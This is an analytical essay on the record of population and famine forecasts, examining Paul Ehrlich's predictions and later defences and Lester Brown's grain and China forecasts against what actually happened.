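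Ehrlich argued that population growth ends either in a "birth rate solution", in which people have fewer children, or in a "death rate solution" of war, disease and famine. He opened the chapter containing his three scenarios by saying that the world was on the verge of the second, and asked what form it might take. He thought it "inevitable" that starvation would be at least one factor in the coming rise in the death rate, and possibly the main one if there was no plague or war. The scenarios vary the mix of causes, but all three include mass famine, and even the one he offered as cheerful has half a billion deaths from starvation.

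### Predictions, projections and conditional forecasts

A prediction is a claim that something will happen, and it is wrong if that thing does not happen by the stated date. A projection is a calculation of what would follow if certain assumptions held, and it becomes a prediction when its author endorses those assumptions. Ehrlich wrote that Calcutta could have 66 million inhabitants in 2000 if current trends continued, "which they cannot". The city came nowhere near that size, but this does not count against him because he had rejected the assumption himself.

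A conditional forecast says that one event will follow if another occurs. One example is the warning in the prologue to *The Population Bomb* that mankind would "breed itself into oblivion" unless the birth rate came into balance with the death rate. If the condition is never met, the forecast goes untested. A scenario commits its author to even less, because it only has to be possible and the author need not say how likely it is.

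*The Population Bomb* contains all four, and the disclaimer applies to only one of them.

| Passage in the 1968 edition | Kind of statement | Covered by the disclaimer? |
|---|---|---|
| Prologue: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Prediction | No |
| Page 17: mass starvation now seems inevitable | Prediction | No |
| Page 24: Calcutta at 66 million people | Projection | No, but Ehrlich rejected its assumption |
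| Page 36: nobody can prevent large-scale famines in the next decade or so | Prediction | No |
| Page 71: an epidemic that kills 500 million is "not inconceivable" | Possibility | No, but the wording is already cautious |
| Page 72: disasters of these kinds will occur | Prediction | No, although it is part of the same sentence |
| Pages 72–80: the wars, plagues and dates in the three stories | Scenario | Yes |

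The half-billion deaths in the third, hopeful scenario also appear elsewhere in the book as an estimate. Ehrlich's appendix reprints a letter in which John Hendrickson told the president of the Lutheran Church in America that only a prolonged miracle could keep 500 million people from starving in the next ten or fifteen years. Hendrickson called that toll "a reasonable guess" only if famine and disease finally pushed governments to act. Although the words are Hendrickson's, Ehrlich chose to print them, and their best case is the same toll that the scenario had presented as one possibility.

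The short last chapter, "What If I'm Wrong?", is a better hedge than the disclaimer because it applies to the whole book. Ehrlich admitted there that he and those who shared his views might be alarmists, and that technology or a change in behaviour might avert disaster, though he found this "highly unlikely". He then adapted the wager of the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God was the safe choice because a believer loses little if there is no God. If Ehrlich was wrong about the famines, he wrote, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier" for having followed his advice.

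Ehrlich made this argument in advance, which counts in its favour and shows that the book did not claim certainty. But his predictions were still forecasts rather than scenarios, because he thought they were highly unlikely to be wrong. In his wager, the consequence of being wrong was a world with too few people, which could easily produce more. He did not count the Indians who might die if the United States took his advice on food aid and the famine forecast was wrong.

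The Ehrlichs also treat the scenarios' successes and failures differently. In 2009 they defended the scenarios for raising matters that people in 1968 should have been thinking about, including famine, plague, American military interventions and nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. They have a point about nuclear winter, because the second scenario describes a climatic catastrophe after a nuclear war, fifteen years before Ehrlich and other scientists published on the subject. But if a scenario is only an aid to thinking, its author earns no credit as a forecaster when part of it comes true. The Ehrlichs can fairly claim that the scenarios raised good questions, provided they accept that a scenario can also mislead people about which questions are urgent.

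### What Ehrlich said in interviews

The distinction is harder to apply when an author says in an interview that similar events will happen. Playboy began an interview taped in April 1970 by asking Ehrlich why he said that the death of the world was imminent. He did not object to the premise, and answered that there were about five times too many people and that they were surviving by using up the planet's capital.

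Later in the interview he said that even if couples stopped at two children, population would keep growing for at least thirty years unless there was a massive increase in the death rate, "which I think we will have". He also said that disaster remained the most likely prospect even on the most optimistic assumptions about technology. The book had called a global epidemic "not inconceivable", but he now called it a possibility "or perhaps I should say the eventual certainty". He was more careful about some other dangers, saying that air pollution "could" lead to mass starvation in the United States within two decades, or perhaps within five years.

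Ehrlich turned the first two of these statements into forecasts by giving a probability. The remark about epidemics is also a prediction, but it has no date, so it can never be proved wrong. The remark about air pollution describes only a possibility, though few *Playboy* readers are likely to have paid much attention to the word "could".

Ehrlich's two starkest statements of 1970 contain no such word. Capital Research Center's *Paul Ehrlich’s Population Dud*, an attack from the American right, quotes his forecast on CBS that "the end will come" sometime in the next fifteen years. The scenarios in his book cover the same time span, and the outcome he forecast resembles the second of them, but he told CBS it would happen, without presenting it as one of three possibilities. The *Mademoiselle* forecast of 100 to 200 million starvation deaths a year does not come from any of the scenarios. Angry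 Bear's *Paul Ehrlich and me* (2026), a blog post written after his death, cites that forecast as proof that events had discredited him.

The future history that Ehrlich wrote for *The Progressive*, with its "Great Die-Off" of four billion people, was a scenario. He wrote it as a look back from the year 2000, and no reader could have taken its precise numbers for estimates. *Reason* was wrong to list it among his failed forecasts without saying that it was a scenario. "Eco-Catastrophe!" is part scenario and part forecast. Most of it is a story in which the oceans die in 1979, but Ehrlich followed the story with a commentary in his own voice that made a vague forecast, telling readers that they were already a long way into the events of the story.

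Ehrlich saw imagined futures partly as a means of persuasion. In *The Population Bomb* he urged professors of English and drama to write novels and plays set in a near future transformed by famine or plague. Such stories persuade best when the audience finds them likely, so people understandably remembered his as predictions. Admirers did too, and in the mid-1970s Mother Earth News introduced an interview with him by telling readers that many of his "predictions" from the late 1960s were already coming horribly true.

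The main charge against Ehrlich rests on the prologue's forecast that hundreds of millions would starve within a decade, not on the scenarios. *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, on the blog Noahpinion, bases the charge on that forecast, which the disclaimer does not cover.

### Three hundred million deaths

The Ehrlichs' other literal defence is that hundreds of millions of people did die. They offered 300 million as a rough total, without a year-by-year calculation. Ehrlich came closest to explaining how to reach such a number about three years earlier, when he told the American broadcaster Voice of America that famine had become "dispersed" (*Author of 'The Population Bomb' Revisits Predictions 40 Years Later*). He said that ten to fifteen million people died each year who would have lived on an adequate diet, which added up to hundreds of millions over the decades.

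The two figures do not match. Ten to fifteen million deaths a year from 1968 to 2009 would total 410 to 615 million, while 300 million deaths over the same period would average about 7.3 million a year. The Ehrlichs may have chosen the lower total out of caution.

The number is believable if it includes every death that hunger contributed to. Very roughly, half a billion children under five died in those four decades. Researchers writing in *The Lancet* in 2013 attributed 45 percent of deaths in this age group to undernutrition. Applied to the whole period, that share gives about 225 million deaths. The true total may well be higher, because undernutrition was more common in the earlier decades and also kills adults.

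Ehrlich was already using a broad definition of famine in 1970, when he told Playboy, "When the number of people starving annually is measured in the millions, that's famine." But he said in the same interview that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year. By his own definition, famine had begun before the 1970s, so forecasting it for the 1970s told readers nothing new. The prologue was alarming because it forecast something much worse than existing hunger.

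A running total of hunger deaths rises even when hunger isn't getting worse. At a constant 10 to 20 million deaths a year, it would reach 300 million in fifteen to thirty years. The forecast was of a rising death rate, so the relevant measure is hunger deaths per thousand people. Ehrlich's 1970 estimate comes to between 2.8 and 5.6 per thousand a year. An average of 7.3 million deaths a year, in a population that averaged a little over five billion, comes to about 1.4. On the Ehrlichs' own numbers, the hunger death rate fell by at least half.

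They could get a different result by starting from the lower figure in the 1968 edition, which was at least three and a half million starvation deaths a year, or about 1 per thousand. Hunger deaths would then have risen by 0.4 per thousand. But this compares a minimum count of starvation deaths with a broad count of deaths from hunger-related disease, so at least part of the rise comes from the change in definition. Even if the whole rise were real, it would be small compared with the world death rate, which was about 13 per thousand and falling.

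Three hundred million deaths over four decades is much closer to the optimists' case in the 1968 book, in which the existing misery continued, than to the outcome Ehrlich predicted.

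## The claim that the forecasts were early, not wrong

Some of the forecasters and their defenders accept that the predicted starvation of hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s did not happen, but say that the disaster is still coming. This defence is hard to refute, because population growth can't continue for ever and nobody can yet check what will happen. Ehrlich used versions of it until he was ninety.

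### How the deadline moved

In 1976 the Paddocks reissued *Famine 1975!* as *Time of Famines: America and the World Food Crises*, with a new introduction and postscript. After the shortages of the previous few years, a reader could reasonably think that the predicted famines had begun, but removing the year also meant that the title could not go out of date.

Ehrlich kept giving dates for a collapse. The American documentary maker Retro Report found a CBS recording from December 1970 in which he said it was very difficult to picture things holding together for "more than another decade or so". Retro Report dates his better-known CBS forecast, that the end would come within fifteen years, to 1 January 1979. Clyde Haberman dates it to 1970 in *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015), his New York Times column accompanying Retro Report's film. The deadline was either 1985 or 1994,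 and both years passed without the collapse.

In June 1974 Mother Earth News asked Ehrlich what the world could expect at best. He said the best practical case he could see was a drastic fall in world population "sometime in the next decade or two". India would break up into feudal states with a half or a third of its people, and Bangladesh and Pakistan would disappear. Over the next twenty years, world population rose from about 4 billion to 5.6 billion, and India gained more than 300 million people.

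In *The Population Explosion* (1990), the Ehrlichs wrote that the population bomb had already gone off. They called a place overpopulated if its inhabitants were degrading its carrying capacity, the largest population it can support indefinitely. *Is the Global Population Bomb Exploding?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes them as writing that "the entire planet and virtually every nation" was already vastly overpopulated by that standard. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer agreed that everything Ehrlich had warned about had happened, and listed deforestation, pollution, lost groundwater and global warming, but not mass famine. The new definition meant that the Ehrlichs didn't have to set another deadline, because it described something already happening. It also replaced a forecast of deaths, which anyone could check, with a judgement about how long soil and water would last.

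By 2018 Ehrlich was again giving a timeframe for disaster, but for a different disaster. He told The Guardian (2018) that a shattering collapse of civilisation was "a near certainty in the next few decades", and that the risk would keep rising as long as economic and political systems pursued perpetual growth. He acknowledged that many details and timings in *The Population Bomb* had been wrong, but thought the book was basically correct. In January 2023 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the next few decades would be "the end of the kind of civilization we're used to", as quoted in The Western Journal's *CBS Kicks Off 2023 with New Scare from Anti-Human Ecologist* (2023).

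| Year of statement | What was to happen | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | The contest between food and population is decided | Nine years | 1977 |
| December 1970 | Things stop holding together | "Another decade or so" | About 1980 |
| 1970 or 1979 | The planet can no longer support humanity | 15 years | 1985 or 1994 |
| 1974 | World population falls drastically | "Decade or two" | 1984–94 |
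| 2018 | Civilisation collapses | "Next few decades" | Around 2050 |
| 2023 | Civilisation as people know it ends | "Next few decades" | Around 2050 |

The time remaining before the disaster Ehrlich predicted grew from nine years to several decades. If he had merely been early, it should have shrunk as the years passed. The expected cause also changed, from a shortage of food to the destruction of the natural world. The 2018 forecast may still come true, but that would not make the famine forecast early, because the two predict disasters with different causes.

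### England in the year 2000

On a visit to London, Ehrlich said that if he were a gambler he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". He also expected the United Kingdom to be a small group of impoverished islands with 70 million hungry people. Later writers give dates for these remarks ranging from 1968 to 1971. The fullest account, in spiked's *Paul Ehrlich and the madness of climate alarmists* (2023), quotes the editor of *New Scientist* on a 1969 visit, when Ehrlich made the bet just before boarding his plane. According to the BBC's *Paul Ehrlich*, he reportedly made the forecast of hungry islands conditional on current trends continuing.

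In 2000 the country had about 59 million people. Ridley points out in *England should no longer exist by now, according to Paul Ehrlich* that obesity had become a bigger problem there than hunger, and that child mortality had fallen by three-quarters since 1971.

The bet was less confident than it sounds. Even money means a 50 percent chance, so a good forecaster should lose half of all such bets, and one loss is weak evidence against the forecaster. Ehrlich could fairly have said so, but instead he told Fox News, in an interview that Ridley quotes, that he would have lost the bet but that the English were having "all kinds of problems, just like everybody else". Those problems don't support his prediction, because he had bet that England would cease to exist.

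Ehrlich gave Retro Report a different explanation in 2015. He said that England did exist in 2000, but that this was "only 14 years ago", and that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person. Econlib (2015) published his words with a reply by the economist Bryan Caplan, who objected that nobody could ever be wrong if this excuse were generally allowed. Another economist, Don Boudreaux, asked in the comments whether "the year 2000" means something different to ecologists.

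Ecologists study forests and soils that change over centuries, and on that scale an error of fifty years is small. Caplan goes too far in saying that Ehrlich deliberately used words in a private sense. Ehrlich may have sincerely expected disaster by 2000 and adopted the longer timescale afterwards.

But Ehrlich had considered a long timescale in 1968 and rejected it. In *The Population Bomb*, he calculated that 900 more years of growth at the then-current rate would produce 60 million billion people, or about 100 for every square yard of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. He set the calculation aside because 900 years was "much too far in the future" to concern people worried about population, and focused on the next nine years instead.

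### The argument from a finite planet

Ehrlich told Retro Report that his basic point was simple: a finite planet with finite resources cannot have infinite population growth. Paul Murtaugh, a statistician, defended him in The New York Times the same year. Murtaugh called the argument irrefutable and wrote that the only uncertainty was about "the timing and severity of the rebalancing". With every step written out, the argument runs:

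1. The Earth is finite, so its population cannot grow for ever.
2. Growth stops only when births fall or deaths rise until the two are equal.
3. Births will not fall far enough in time.
4. Therefore deaths will rise until growth stops, and only the date is uncertain.

The first two steps are true of any species. In *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), the neurologist Steven Novella quotes Murtaugh and replies that these steps are truisms and that the parts Ehrlich added were wrong. The conclusion depends on the claim that births won't fall far enough, which people who say that only the timing is uncertain tend to leave out.

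Ehrlich argued in 1971 that the forecasts were early, not wrong. He mocked "professional optimists" who greeted every drop in birth rates as the end of the population explosion. He compared them to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero on 21 December to three below on the 22nd and concludes that spring is coming. He was right that a small change over a short period proves little, but spring does eventually follow winter, so his analogy doesn't rule out a lasting fall in birth rates.

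In 1974 Ehrlich told Mother Earth News that six or seven years earlier he would have said Americans were "doomed" to have a higher birth rate in 1974 than in 1968, because more women would be of childbearing age. The rate had dropped instead. He thought he had underestimated how many women did not want large families, and said that if anything made him optimistic, it was this trend. Yet in the same interview he still forecast that early deaths would drastically reduce the world's population.

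Birth rates then fell in most of the world. *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)* (Null, 2015) reports that by 2015 women in North America, Europe, Latin America, North Africa and Asia were having about two children each or fewer. Null argues that most people have smaller families once they have the choice and the means. World population grew by a little over 2 percent a year in the late 1960s and now grows by less than 1 percent, even though the death rate has also fallen. Moss (2026) describes governments in several rich economies trying to raise birth rates because their workforces are shrinking.

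Part of the argument is still valid. Fertility remains high in much of sub-Saharan Africa. A population also keeps growing for decades after couples start having only two children, because so many young people have yet to become parents. In 2024 the UN projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

A population can also stop growing and still be too large. If people are in overshoot, living above carrying capacity by running down soil and water, deaths could rise after births have fallen. Novella does not expect civilisation to collapse, but he grants that a population this large has less room for error and depends on technology to stay alive. The historian Derek Hoff, writing in The Conversation, thinks Ehrlich's warnings deserve "a new and less hysterical hearing", since lower birth rates would still help with global environmental problems. Overshoot is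 a real danger, but arithmetic alone doesn't make a crash certain. Anyone predicting one has to show that people are using up particular resources faster than they can replace them or learn to do without them.

### How many quiet decades count against a theory

Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and a former student of Ehrlich's, says he believed the forecasts completely. In October 1969 he organised a public fast for 60 people and told a television crew that anyone thinking of having a third child ought to go hungry for a week. He later changed his mind, and in the Retro Report film he asks, "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you decide that your reason for expecting it was wrong? He now thinks that people defused the population bomb by moving to cities and escaping poverty, but he still credits Ehrlich with drawing attention to the damage that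 population growth can do to the environment.

If a theory gives a rate, Brand's question has a numerical answer. Suppose a theory gives a 50 percent chance of mass famine in each decade, regardless of what happened in earlier decades. The chance of one decade without mass famine is then 50 percent, and the chance of two in a row is 25 percent. For the five decades from the 1970s to the 2010s it is

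0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

This is the chance of five quiet decades if the theory is true, not the chance that the theory is true. The updating rule also requires the chance of five quiet decades under a rival theory. If mass famine has a 5 percent chance per decade under the rival, that chance is 77 percent, about 25 times as high as under the famine theory. Someone who was 75 percent sure of the famine theory in 1970 should therefore have been about 11 percent sure by 2020. That person should have thought the theory more likely false than true after two quiet decades, and someone who began 99 percent sure should have thought so after eight.

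A defender could reply that the risk was never constant, because it rises as people use up soil and water. If the chance of mass famine was 10 percent in the 1970s and rose by ten points each decade to 50 percent in the 2010s, there was a 15 percent chance of getting through all five decades without one. That theory is respectable, and it implies a bold forecast, a 60 percent chance of mass famine in the 2020s. But Ehrlich did not hold it in 1968, when he thought famine in the 1970s was almost certain.

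Earthquake scientists also cannot predict the date of an earthquake, but they do publish probabilities. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. If none occurs, people can count that as evidence against the survey's model, which put the chance of that outcome at only 28 percent.

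A theory that mass famine will come "sooner or later" doesn't specify how likely famine is in a given decade, so its defenders can choose a probability afterwards to fit whatever happened. If they choose 1 percent per decade, the chance of five decades without mass famine is 95 percent, and five such decades hardly count against the theory. But a forecaster who had used that probability in 1968 would have given the 1970s a 99 percent chance of passing without mass famine, and could not have justified raising the alarm or telling the United States to stop sending grain to India.

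Ehrlich told Retro Report that he had "expressed more certainty" because he was trying to get people to act. If so, he was less certain than his published forecasts implied, and his readers had no way of knowing how much less. In the same interview he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

### The dispute over "premature"

The New York Times obituary of March 2026 said that Ehrlich had faced criticism "when his predictions proved premature". The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* (2026) replied that the predictions were "the antithesis of reality". The Blaze's *NYT is getting crushed online for downplaying infamous 'population bomb' false alarm* (2026) collected similar objections. The data scientist John Aziz wrote that the predictions were wrong, not premature, and that Ehrlich's whole understanding of the world was wrong too.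 The city planner M. Nolan Gray also blamed Ehrlich's recommendations for coerced sterilisations and abortions, which is a serious charge but doesn't bear on whether the famines were late.

Another article, the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*, rejects the claim that the forecasts were "premature" because the world death rate fell from 17 per thousand in 1960 to seven in 2019. Starting in 1960 exaggerates the fall, since China was then in the middle of its great famine, but the rate also fell after 1968.

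"Premature" is the wrong word for the forecasts that had dates. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and no later famine can make that true. Calling his broader expectation of a crash premature assumes that the crash will come, which nobody in 2026 can know. Aziz's verdict on Ehrlich's whole understanding is also too sweeping, because failed famine forecasts do not show that people can keep depleting soil and water indefinitely. In June 2026, Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* mentioned critics who faulted him for never acknowledging that some predictions "may have been premature or wrong". But he had told The Guardian in 2018 that many of the timings were wrong, though he never accepted that the theory behind them was.

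## Lester Brown's repeated warnings and the food price rises of 2007–2011

If the famine forecasters were merely early, later forecasts built on the same theory should have been more accurate. The agronomist Lester Brown's forecasts are a good test because he published warnings about food, usually with figures, for almost fifty years. He started at the US Department of Agriculture and later founded two research groups in Washington, the Worldwatch Institute in 1974 and the Earth Policy Institute in 2001. When food prices rose steeply in 2007 and 2008, and again in 2010 and 2011, many people thought events had finally proved him right.

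### From surplus to scarcity

In 1965, the year the monsoon failed in India, Brown wrote that the food problem in poor regions might be "one of the most nearly insoluble problems facing man" in the coming decades. Five years later, in *Seeds of Change* (1970), he was optimistic. He ranked the Green Revolution almost level with the Marshall Plan as a success of American aid, and he expected research stations and companies to keep producing new crop varieties. Many of the problems he foresaw for the 1970s were those of abundance, such as overloaded grain markets, falling cereal prices and a shortage of jobs. He urged Japan to open its market to Asia's surplus rice.

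In *The Food Prospect*, Brown recalled that large surplus stocks and idle farmland had looked likely to last a long time, but both disappeared suddenly in 1972 and 1973. His book *By Bread Alone* (1974), written with Erik Eckholm, treated rising incomes as well as population as a pressure on grain supplies, because as people earn more they eat more meat, which takes several times its weight in grain to produce. The same year he forecast "chronic scarcities and rising prices", but real grain prices fell for most of the next three decades.

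Reason's *Never Right, But Never in Doubt*, an attack on Brown by the science writer Ronald Bailey, lists the warnings that followed. In 1981 Brown wrote that food production's lead over population growth was narrowing, and in 1989 that hunger was "again at the door". In 1995 he thought humanity's greatest challenge might soon be "just making it to the next harvest". Most of these warnings came soon after a drought or a jump in prices, just as his optimistic book had followed several good harvests. Brown seems to have treated the current state of the grain market, good or bad, as the start of a trend. He changed his mind more readily than Ehrlich, but after 1974 he did not return to the optimism of 1970.

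Brown's favourite measure was the carryover stock, the number of days the world could live on the grain still in store when the new harvest begins. In 1974 he put it at 26 days, but by 1988 he had raised his estimate for that year to 61. He also raised his figures for 1976, from 31 days to 79, and for 1980, from 40 to 71. Bailey takes these comparisons from the Population Research Institute, an anti-abortion group, but they are easy to check against Brown's publications. Revisions were unavoidable because grain stocks are hard to count and some governments kept theirs secret. But all three revisions were upward, so the original warnings had overstated the shortage. The revised figures still support part of Brown's argument, since prices soared both in 1974, when stocks were about 61 days, and in 2008, when they were about 62.

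From 1984 Worldwatch also issued an annual report, *State of the World*. Bovard called Brown and his institute "a cross between Chicken Little and King Midas" in *37 Years Ago*, a column first printed in The Wall Street Journal in 1989. Others took Brown more seriously, and in the mid-1990s an essay in The New York Review of Books drew attention to his finding that the world grain harvest had barely grown in five years.

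That finding was accurate, and grain per person had been falling since the mid-1980s. But the stagnation did not last. Brown's figures imply a world harvest of about 1,700 million tons in 1994, or roughly 300 kilograms per person. FAO (2026) forecasts 3,000 million tons for 2026, or about 360 kilograms per person.

### Who would feed China?

Brown made his most specific forecast in a 1994 magazine article, which he expanded into a book the next year. In *Who will feed China?*, he argued that demand for food would collide with natural limits in China's booming economy rather than in a destitute country like Somalia.

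In *Who Will Feed China?*, adapted from his book for E Magazine, Brown argued that people use more grain as they grow richer because they eat more meat and eggs, while factories, roads and houses take over farmland. The Chinese economy had grown by 56 percent in four years. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were already crowded when they industrialised, and had lost between 42 and 52 percent of their grain land. By 1994 the three together imported 71 percent of their grain. China in 1990 had as little grain land per person as Japan had in 1950, and was losing 1.4 percent of it a year. Its cities were also taking water from the irrigated fields that produced nearly four-fifths of its grain.

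Brown expected China's harvest to fall by at least 20 percent by 2030, according to ChinaFile's *Is There Enough Chinese Food?*, a critical review of his argument. *The Future of China's Grain Market* (Crook and Colby 1996), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin, compared forecasts of China's grain imports. Its chart showed Worldwatch's forecast of 207 to 369 million tons for 2030, on a scale that otherwise stopped at 100 million.

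Simple arithmetic gives almost exactly that range. By Brown's measure, which counts rice after milling and leaves out soybeans, China harvested about 340 million tons in 1990. A 20 percent fall would leave 272 million. If 1.6 billion people each used 300 kilograms a year, as the Chinese did in the early 1990s, they would need 480 million tons and have to import 208 million. At 400 kilograms each, they would need 640 million and import 368 million. The whole world then exported only about 200 million tons of grain a year, so Brown expected China to drive up prices everywhere.

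The latest full year for which China has published figures is 2025.

| | Brown's forecast for 2030 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal harvest | About 270 million tons | 660 million tons (about 600 million with rice milled) |
| Cereal imports | 207–369 million tons | 25.8 million tons |
| Share of grain grown at home | As low as 41 percent | About 96 percent |
| Soybean harvest | Not included | 20.9 million tons |
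| Soybean imports | Not included | 111.8 million tons |

The cereal harvest figure comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Bulletin on the National Grain Production in 2025* (2025), and the cereal import figure comes from SunSirs' *China's Agricultural Import and Export Performance in 2025* (2026), which relays agriculture ministry data. The Chinese government's larger total for "grain" imports, about 140 million tons in 2025, includes soybeans, so it is not directly comparable with Brown's forecast.

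Cereal imports in 2025 were about half those of the year before, so the 2025 figure overstates China's self-sufficiency. But even in the record year, 2021, imports were about 65 million tons, less than a third of Brown's lowest figure. They would have to grow eightfold between 2025 and 2030 to reach that figure. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Bulletin on the National Summer Grain Output in 2026* (2026) reports that the summer harvest grew by another 0.7 percent.

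Brown was wrong about the harvest chiefly because he expected China to lose land as its neighbours had. He put its grain area at 85.7 million hectares in 1994. The 2025 harvest and yield imply that farmers sowed about 100 million hectares with cereals, counting double-cropped fields twice. Yields also rose, to 6.6 tons per hectare. The population, which Brown expected to peak at 1.66 billion in 2045, peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021.

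More moderate forecasters also overestimated China's imports. SCMP's *Crisis fears drive hunger for change* reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences expected a shortfall of 40 million tons by 2000. Purdue University's *More Grains for China by 2000* projected 22 million tons of imports for that year. In 1995, when imports reached about 15 million tons, Brown published a follow-up, *China's food problem*, subtitled "the massive imports begin". By 2000 China was exporting more cereals than it imported.

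### The soybean defence

Brown's defenders point to China's soybean imports. Ethical Markets' *Who Will Feed China?* calls him "prescient" because China had become a leading grain importer and bought 60 percent of the soybeans traded worldwide. Brown later explained that the Communist Party had chosen to give up self-sufficiency in soybeans to concentrate on grain. In 1995 China grew nearly all of the 14 million tons of soybeans it used. By 2010 it still grew 14 million tons but used nearly 70 million, mostly to feed animals.

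This defence is stronger than it looks. Chinese farmers harvest about two tons of soybeans per hectare, so growing the 112 million tons that China imported in 2025 would have taken about 56 million hectares. At China's average cereal yield, the same land would have produced roughly 370 million tons of grain, which happens to match the top of Brown's range. This estimate is too high, since farmers would probably have grown the soybeans on poorer land. Still, China depends on a very large area of foreign farmland, mostly in Brazil, which supplied 73.6 percent of its soybean imports in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

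Brown was therefore right that richer Chinese people would eat far more meat and that China could not grow all the feed. In 2025 China produced over 100 million tons of meat for the first time, according to Dim Sums' *China* (2026), a post on a blog about Chinese farming. But he was wrong to forecast a collapsing grain harvest and a fight over scarce exports. The harvest grew by about three-quarters, and Brazilian farmers planted enough soybeans to meet the new demand. Most Chinese farm prices fell in 2025, according to the same post.

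A different defence is that the book changed Chinese policy. According to E Magazine's *A Shot Heard 'Round China*, the government answered the book at a press conference, insisting that "the Chinese people will feed themselves". In 1998 the Beijing economist Lu Mai said that Brown seemed to have acquired "guru status in high places". The book may have strengthened the case for protecting farmland, but China's leaders, who had lived through the famine of 1959–61, already had good reason to want a secure harvest.

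### Brown's record

In *Full Planet, Empty Plates* (2012), Brown turned from China to the whole world, writing that an era of food abundance was giving way to one of scarcity. He argued that unless governments reversed the trends in population, soil, water, climate and biofuels, food prices would keep rising and hunger would keep spreading until they brought down society. He thought a breakdown in the food supply "could be anytime". Asked in January 2013 how close the world was to running out of food, he told Science Friday (2013), "No one knows for sure."

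| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | New seeds would bring surpluses and falling cereal prices | Wrong for the mid-1970s, largely right for the next three decades |
| 1974 | Chronic scarcity and rising prices | Wrong: real prices fell to a low around 2002 |
| 1981 and 1989 | Food production would lose ground to population | Partly right: grain per person fell for most of two decades, but calories per person rose |
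| 1995 | Richer Chinese people would eat more meat, which would require more feed | Right |
| 1995 | China's grain harvest would fall by at least 20 percent by 2030 | Wrong so far: up by about three-quarters by 2025 |
| 1995 | China would import 207–369 million tons of grain in 2030 | Wrong so far for cereals; he did not foresee the soybean imports |
| 2012 | Food prices would keep rising unless policies changed | Wrong for the rest of the decade; a new peak came in 2022 |
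| 2012 | Hunger would keep spreading unless policies changed | Roughly level until 2019, then higher during the pandemic |
| 2012 | Exporters would be tempted to ban exports when prices jumped | Right, as in 2022 |

Brown was better at forecasting demand than supply. He saw early how much grain the world would feed to animals and turn into motor fuel, and even Bailey agrees with him about ethanol subsidies and export bans. But he repeatedly underestimated how much more farmers would grow once prices rose. His optimistic forecast of 1970 was more accurate about the following thirty years than his warning of 1974.

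### Malthus returns, 2007–2011

The FAO Food Price Index is the standard measure of world food prices. It averages the export prices of cereals, vegetable oils, meat, dairy products and sugar, weighted by their shares of trade (FAO 2026). On the current scale, where the 2014–16 average is 100, the index rose roughly 60 percent, from about 73 in 2006 to 118 in 2008. It fell to 92 in 2009 during the recession, then rose over 40 percent to 132 in 2011.

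These are average prices for food traded in bulk, and their effect on a family depends on what it eats. In *The New Geopolitics of Food*, Brown (2011) pointed out that a 75 percent rise in wheat prices might add ten cents to a two-dollar American loaf, because most of the loaf's price covers things other than wheat. A family in New Delhi that buys wheat and grinds it at home pays nearly the whole increase. Such families may spend 50 to 70 percent of their income on food. Food riots broke out in several countries in 2008, and Haiti's prime minister lost office after days of unrest.

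In March 2008 The Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "New Limits to Growth Revive Malthusian Fears". The economist Tyler Cowen urged fellow libertarians to take the new pessimism about food seriously. A reply in Econlib (2010) argued from past experience that "disasters are milder than predicted". That is a fair reason to doubt any one warning, but it cannot rule out a civilisation-scale disaster, since nobody would be left to record an earlier one.

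Jeremy Grantham, the British investor who co-founded the American fund manager GMO, made the boldest case. In *Time to Wake Up*, a letter to GMO's clients, Grantham (2011) argued that Malthus had correctly described human history up to his own time, and that coal, oil and gas had then suspended the limits on population, perhaps until about 2050. GMO's index of 33 commodities had fallen by 1.2 percent a year in real terms for a century, or about 70 percent in total, but it regained all of that between 2002 and 2011. Grantham called this "The Great Paradigm Shift" and blamed it mainly on growing demand from China. He said he now had rising prices to support his case, which the resource pessimists of the 1970s had never had.

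GMO tried to show that the old trend had ended by measuring how far each price stood above it and converting the distance into odds, assuming that prices vary along a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. The odds were 1 in 120 for wheat, 1 in 14,000 for corn and 1 in 2.2 million for iron ore. The last figure is the chance of so high a price if the old trend and the bell curve both hold, but Grantham read it as the chance that iron ore was still on its old trend. A long but temporary boom would explain such a price as well as a permanent change would. Farmers need a season or two to respond to high prices and mining companies may need ten years, so prices can stay far above trend for a long time and still come down.

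Grantham gave some caveats that Brown did not. He expected the weather to improve after an exceptionally bad year, and he warned investors that China might stumble. In a second letter, GMO's *Resource Limitations 2*, he said that plenty of experts would disagree with each of his statements. He also set a test for oil prices, though not for food prices. He guessed that oil now varied around $75 a barrel in 2010 dollars instead of $35, and that it would take 15 to 20 years to know whether he was right. From 2015 to 2025 oil mostly cost between $40 and $60 in 2010 dollars, about halfway between his two figures.

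### Why prices rose

Population growth is a poor explanation for the sudden rise in prices, because the world added about 80 million people a year both before and during it. Ethanol is a better explanation, judging by Brown's own figures. World grain consumption grew by 21 million tons a year from 1990 to 2005 and by 45 million a year from 2005 to 2011. American distilleries' use of grain for ethanol had been growing by only about 2 million tons a year, but from 2005 to 2011 it grew by 14 million a year, from about 41 million tons to 127 million. Ethanol therefore accounts for about half of the acceleration in grain consumption, though distillers sell roughly a third of the grain back as animal feed, so the net effect is smaller.

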